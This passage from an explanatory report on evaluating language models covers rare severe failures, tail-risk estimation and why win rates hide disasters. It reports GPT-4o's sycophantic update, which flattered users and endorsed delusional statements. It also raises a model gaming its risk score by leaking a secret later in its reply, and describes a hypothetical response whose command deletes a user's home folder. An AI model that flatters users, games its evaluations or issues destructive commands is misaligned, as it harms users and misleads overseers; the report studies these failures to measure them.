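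They then tried to predict the highest failure rate among unseen prompts. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the results on the other 70% well. But the split was random, so wordings of the same request could be in both groups. Real users will also send requests of kinds the test didn't include.

### Directing samples to the tail

Bourigault and colleagues estimate CVaR for systems that work in several steps, such as a model that answers a question and then reviews its own answer. Complete runs are wasteful because few of them reach the situations that lead to the worst results. If the evaluator can restart the system from any situation, it is better to use more queries in the situations where uncertainty affects CVaR most.

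A small pilot sample estimates that effect. If $\sigma_g$ is the spread of the effects of single queries in situation $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of queries spent there, the expected squared error of the CVaR estimate is roughly

$$\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

The error is smallest when each situation gets queries in proportion to its $\sigma_g$. For example, if two situations have $\sigma_g$ values of 1 and 3, splitting 100 queries evenly between them gives an error of 0.20, while splitting them 25 and 75 gives 0.16.

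In a simulated navigation task, the method's squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same amount of sampling. The method was less reliable with language models, because the pilot sample can miss the rare outcome that matters, and the method then assigns too few queries to it. On multiple-choice questions with repeated review, the basic method did worse than an even split of queries for two of six models. A more cautious version, which also gives queries to frequently visited situations, reduced the squared error to less than a tenth of the even split's for all six. On financial questions with six model calls per run, its squared error with one small model was 29% to 64% of the error from complete runs.

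These savings require restarting the system partway through, so they don't apply to a policy that gives one response to each prompt. The experiments with language models used fixed sets of recorded behaviour, not live systems. When imperfect results are rarer than the chosen worst fraction, CVaR moves with the mean, so directing queries to the tail is no better than directing them to whatever makes the mean uncertain. On the financial questions, the simpler mean-based allocation was as good or better.

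### Multilevel estimation

A very small probability is easier to estimate as a product of larger ones. If 10% of responses exceed a first level of severity, 10% of those exceed a second and 20% of those exceed a third, the probability that a response exceeds all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Each factor is large enough to measure with a moderate sample.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this method to responses that are far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. They start with 1,000 random prompts and set the first level so that the worst 100 responses pass it. From the prompts that produced those responses, they generate 900 new ones whose responses also pass. They then set a higher level in the same way and continue until they reach the target severity. After $m-1$ intermediate levels, the estimate is $0.1^{m-1}$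 times the share of the last set that reaches the target.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. The method estimated a probability of about one in 3,000 using 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct samples would contain about one such response on average, and none 29% of the time. Across 12 models, the method needed between 200 and 3,700 evaluations. It needed 200 where the behaviour was common enough for direct sampling to work.

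Unlike importance sampling, the method works without access to the model's weights. But it needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the failure. Length is such a score when the failure is an extremely long response. If the failure is deleting a user's files, there may be no milder version of it that would score at an intermediate level.

The larger limitation is the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate them from a mathematical distribution over strings of tokens, so that every prompt has a defined probability. These strings don't resemble what users type, and using a different model to define the distribution changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results can be used to compare models on a common set of artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues emphasise that the results are not estimates of how often users will see the failure. They checked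 four of their estimates against direct sampling and found good agreement, but estimates of much smaller probabilities remain untested.

### Forecasting from risk scores

Forecasting needs no failures in the sample at all. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. It gives every prompt a continuous risk score that measures how close the policy comes to failing, such as a transformed probability of a harmful response. It then fits a straight line to the highest scores:

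$$\log\Pr[\text{score}>t]\approx at+b$$

If one prompt in ten scores above 1, one in 100 above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 6. So an evaluator with a few thousand prompts can forecast the score of the riskiest prompt among millions.

The forecast is accurate only if the line continues beyond the observed scores and the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining risk as the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the highest risk was almost 100 times the forecast.

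They also built a test that shows the cause. A model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are much more dangerous than the rest. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the sample has none, the line describes only the milder prompts. A better way of fitting it wouldn't help, because the scores on mild prompts carry little information about the dangerous ones.

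Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password test and 14 in a simulated navigation task. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training used prompts of the same kinds as the final test. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, but the researchers checked for such leaks and found none.

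The extra training in this remedy produces a new policy, so an evaluator who has to judge a finished policy must measure its average reward and its win rate against the base policy again.

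## Reporting preference and severity together

A very bad response hardly affects the win rate, so an evaluator who finds one has to report it alongside the win rate. In a few evaluations, people recorded both which response they preferred and how bad the responses were, so we can check how much we can learn about severity from their preferences alone.

### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare language models' answers to medical questions. At least 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A rating of −1 means that the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means that it is dangerous or seriously misleading.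 The study counts both as failures.

The table shows six of the models. The preference score comes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Average harmlessness rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 0.87 |
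| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 0.83 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to Gemini 2.5 Flash 52% of the time and to Llama 3.3 79% of the time, yet its failure rate is about two and a half times that of either. Preference score and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated across the 12 models in the study's full table, with a correlation of about −0.06. (A chart in the study gives −0.61, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) The average rating doesn't reveal the failures much better, since GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash are only 0.10 apart on a scale from −2 to +2.

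The main weakness of this comparison is that the models answered different cases. Specialists chose models relevant to their own work, and models that can read images got more of the hard image cases. On heart traces (ECGs), 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, against 3.6% in reproductive health. A preference score compares two answers to the same case, so a hard case affects both models, but a model's failure rate rises if it gets more of the hard cases. The gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash could come from a different mix of specialties, but not from images, because neither model received any.

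The individual votes avoid this problem because the same clinician voted on and rated both answers to a case. Elhassan and colleagues compared the preferred answer's ratings with the other answer's in 5,168 comparisons with complete data.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Same rating | Preferred answer rated lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
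| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues combine the last two columns and conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal on a given criterion. This is correct, but in nearly all of those votes the two answers were rated equally on that criterion, so the clinician had to choose on other grounds. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the higher-rated answer 93% of the time for harmlessness and 97% for accuracy. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement between votes and ratings, because a clinician who liked an answer may also have rated it as safer. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the study's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least within a single pair of answers.

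An answer can win a comparison and still be unsafe, though, as in the earlier example of the superficial refusal. Nine in ten answers about the heart traces failed, so most of the winning answers must have failed too.

Elhassan and colleagues also built a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they reversed the vote and refitted the ranking model. This changed the order of the language models. But a reversed vote still counts as one win, however dangerous the losing answer was. The adjustment would change nothing in the 200-prompt example, because the very bad response has already lost.

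### How badly GPT-5 lost

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts from each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's work on the same task, without being told which is which. On 220 tasks, they rated the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, as better 39% of the time. Other experts then graded the work that had lost.

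| Grade | Share of GPT-5's losses |
| --- | --- |
| The model's work was actually better | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% |

"Catastrophic" covers work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The win rate counts a catastrophic loss the same as a loss by a report that lacked some helpful detail. If GPT-5 lost every comparison it didn't win, catastrophic losses made up about 1.8% of all its work.

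The 3% is rough. The second group of experts disagreed with the first about who had won in almost a quarter of cases, and they may also disagree about what is catastrophic. The study graded only the model's losses and didn't grade the human professionals' work in the same way, so the figure doesn't show whether giving the tasks to GPT-5 would make catastrophes more common.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money a model could save, and they acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their figures are detailed enough to work out how much that matters. A professional's work on one task costs $361 on average. Checking the model's attempt costs $86, and the professional then has to redo the 61% of tasks where the attempt isn't good enough. The average cost is

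$$86+0.61\times 361\approx \$306$$

plus less than a dollar for the model itself, so the saving is about $54 per task. If the check never caught a catastrophic mistake, the saving would disappear once the average mistake cost about $3,000. If it caught nine in ten, the break-even cost would be about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that, and a badly formatted spreadsheet won't. The win rate is an input to this calculation, but it can't settle the result.

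### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. It launched the update because users seemed to like it.

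The flattery in this case was widespread and mostly mild, so a few disasters hidden by a good win rate were only a small part of the problem. A judge who recognised flattery as a fault would have counted many small losses, and the win rate would have fallen, but the users counted them as wins. Averaging scores from the same users wouldn't have helped, because people who enjoy flattery will score it highly. OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which is a fault in the judge rather than in how the verdicts are combined.

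Severity does matter for some users. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. For someone in a mental health crisis, that could be a very bad response in the sense used here. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a failure that seriously affected one user in a million each week would affect 500 people a week. A week-long test on 10,000 users would have a 99% chance of including no such case. OpenAI's accounts don't say how many responses were this serious, so outsiders can't tell how much those responses contributed to the harm.

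OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. That amounts to a minimum standard that a model must meet before user preference counts.

### Median, trimmed mean and clipped mean

Some evaluators would prefer a single number that reflects the size of ordinary differences without being dominated by one response. In the 200-prompt example, the fine-tuned policy comes out ahead on three common measures of this kind. The median paired difference is +1. The mean difference is +0.22 after trimming 5% at each end, which drops the ten highest and ten lowest differences, and +0.18 after clipping every difference to between −5 and +5 points.

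The table varies the number of very bad responses to show what expected reward and win rate each leave out. In every column, the fine-tuned policy wins 120 prompts by 1 point each and loses 80. The losses are all by 1 point in the first column, but one is by 100 points in the second column and ten are by 100 points in the third.

| Summary | No disaster | One disaster | Ten disasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
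| Win rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean | +0.20 | −0.295 | −4.75 |
| Median | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean trimmed by 5% at each end | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Mean clipped at 5 points | +0.20 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The median gives almost no information here beyond the win rate. If all 80 losses were by 100 points, the median would still be +1, but the mean would be −39.4.

The trimmed mean excludes every disastrous response as long as there are no more than ten. With an eleventh, one remains after trimming, and the trimmed mean drops from +0.22 to −0.33. An evaluator who trims 5% is therefore treating failures on up to 5% of prompts as if they don't matter, perhaps without meaning to.

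The clipped mean at least falls with each disaster. But it counts a 100-point loss as a 5-point loss, so it takes ten disasters in 200 prompts to cancel the ordinary gains. Someone who sees only the +0.18 can't tell whether it comes from one disaster or from slightly fewer ordinary wins.

### Wins weighted by margin

A judge can also rate how much better one response is than another. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare models' answers to 1,024 tasks from real users on a five-point scale: +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one. Because model judges tend to favour long answers, *WildBench* counts a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters.

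If the ordinary differences in the example are slight and the very bad response is much worse, the average is

$$\frac{120\times 0.5-79\times 0.5-1}{200}=+0.0975$$

The example's result would be +0.10 if the disaster were one more slight loss. The disaster counts as two slight losses. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares models' hypotheses, scores the same five levels as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 of a win. On that scale, the example's result is 54.9%, or 55.0% with a slight loss in place of the disaster.

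Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, also uses five verdicts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, explain that a big loss costs a model more than a small one, which they found effective for telling models apart. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model and convert the result to a win rate against a fixed opponent. Suppose a big loss counts as $m$ ordinary losses. If we simply count the weighted wins and losses, the example's win rate becomes

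$$\frac{120}{120+79+m}$$

With $m=3$, the weighted win rate is 59.4%. It falls below 50% only when $m$ is greater than 41, the same threshold as for the mean. Weighting can therefore make a win rate reflect a disaster only if the weight is about as large as the harm. An evaluator who can specify that weight could calculate expected reward directly.

The weights in these benchmarks had a different purpose. WildBench and the later Arena-Hard paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), both evaluate their benchmarks by how well they reproduce Chatbot Arena's rankings, which ignore the margin of each win, so high agreement is no evidence that the weights reflect harm. WildBench also scores single answers from 1 to 10, but the bottom of that scale is for answers that make no sense, and dangerous answers often do make sense.

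The verdicts also depend on how harsh the judge is. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus tended not to rate one answer "significantly better", while GPT-4-Turbo penalised errors heavily. Claude sometimes identified an error but still treated it as minor, especially in coding and mathematics, where a small mistake can ruin the answer. Switching from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude raised one model's score from 23.1 to 46.6, though leniency was not the only difference between the judges. The two judges agreed 80% of the time, but this figure counts verdicts one level apart as agreement. It therefore misses disagreements between "slightly worse" and "much worse", which matter most for severity.

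### A failure limit before the win rate

An evaluator can instead assess severity and preference separately, considering a policy's win rate only if the policy first meets a limit on failures. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson propose a rule of this kind in *SHARP* (2026). They scored 11 models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts for harm and calculated each model's CVaR for the worst 5% of responses. Their rule rejects any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen tolerance, whatever its average.

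With a tolerance of 3.6, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass with a CVaR of 3.50 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fail with 3.78, even though Claude's average risk was slightly lower. They are the only two models in the table that change order when ranked by CVaR instead of average risk. This is probably because the risk score rises steeply with severity, so a few severe responses already raise the average. Adding a CVaR limit is much more useful with a win rate than with average risk.

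The two steps also correct each other. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a low risk score may mean a model refuses or dodges questions. A model that refuses everything would pass almost any limit on failures but would lose most comparisons on ordinary prompts.

If the evaluator in the 200-prompt example allows very bad responses on at most 0.2% of prompts, one failure in 200 is too little data to show whether the policy meets the limit. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. If the harm is irreversible, the policy should fail until a larger test shows that its rate of very bad responses is low enough.

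A pass also doesn't show how close the policy came to the limit. Because a single limit treats all failures alike, it helps to set a separate limit for each grade of severity. An evaluator might accept bad but harmless work on one prompt in 50, and irreversible harm on no more than one in 100,000. If the base policy already exceeds a limit, rejecting the fine-tuned policy could leave users with something worse, so the evaluator needs both policies' failure rates.

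### The win ratio

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment can affect both death and less serious outcomes. A traditional analysis counts only each patient's first event, so it may count a short hospital stay and ignore a later death. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) describes an alternative that pairs patients on the new treatment with similar patients on the old one. In each pair, the patient who died of heart disease first loses. If that doesn't decide the pair, the patient who went to hospital with heart failure first loses. The win ratio is the number of pairs the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

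The same method works for language models. If exactly one of the two responses caused serious harm, the other wins. Otherwise, the response with the higher reward wins.

| Level | Fine-tuned wins | Fine-tuned loses | Passed down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm | 0 | 1 | 199 |
| Higher reward | 120 | 79 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | |

The win ratio is 120/80, or 1.5, which is equivalent to the 60% win rate. Comparing the gravest outcome first doesn't change this, because the very bad response had already lost its pair. It changes the result only when a harmful response would otherwise have won, as a fluent but dangerous medical answer or a flattering one might. Trials without matched pairs compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other. That wouldn't help here either, since the very bad response would lose 200 of 40,000 comparisons, which is still 0.5%.

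Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) object in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* that the win ratio gives every level the same weight and ignores ties. Both objections apply to language models. A win on serious harm counts no more than a win on style. In the earlier case where fine-tuning removes one disaster and leaves 199 ties, the ratio is infinite because the ties are ignored and there are no losses to divide by.

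The order of the levels is also a value judgment. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct*, an analysis of a stroke trial, ranked survival first but notes that some patients and families may not want a longer life with severe disability. *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, a review, says researchers choose the hierarchy partly for statistical power. For a language model, adding a level with many wins can make a result statistically significant even when the most important level has hardly any data. The counts at each level are therefore more useful than the ratio. For example, the first row of the table above shows a disaster that can't be seen in the total.

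### A report for the example

None of these summaries can replace a plain statement of how often the policy won and what happened when it failed. A report on the 200-prompt example can include both, along with the very bad response itself.

Suppose the very bad response answered a user who wanted to free up space on a laptop. The base policy's response explained how to find large files. The fine-tuned policy's response gave a command that was supposed to clear temporary files but would have deleted the user's whole home folder. The evaluator assumed that the user had no backup and scored it 100 points lower than the base policy's response. The report could then read as follows.

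| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sample | 200 unrelated prompts, one response per policy on each |
| Win rate | 60%: 120 wins, 80 losses, no ties (95% interval 53.1% to 66.5%) |
| Mean paired difference | −0.295 points (95% interval −1.29 to +0.70) |
| The same without the worst response | +0.21 points on 199 prompts (95% interval +0.07 to +0.34) |
| Ordinary losses | 79, each by 1 point |
| Very bad responses, fine-tuned policy | 1 of 200 (95% interval 0.01% to 2.8%); 100 points, irreversible |
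| Very bad responses, base policy | 0 of 200 (rates up to 1.5% remain possible) |
| Worst response | A command that deletes the user's home folder, described as clearing temporary files |
| Finding | The fine-tuned policy usually gives the better response. The test doesn't show whether it is better on average, and it can cause irreversible loss of data. |

The mean without the worst response shows how much the result depends on one prompt, and it shouldn't be reported as the main result. The evaluator should define a very bad response before looking at the scores, or the count of failures will depend on how the rest of the results turned out. It is also worth rerunning the prompt, perhaps 50 times with each policy, because a command that appears in half of the responses is a different problem from one that appears once.

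The report should include the full prompt and both responses, or a description of them if publishing them would help someone cause harm. Readers can then judge whether the score fits their own circumstances, such as whether they keep backups.
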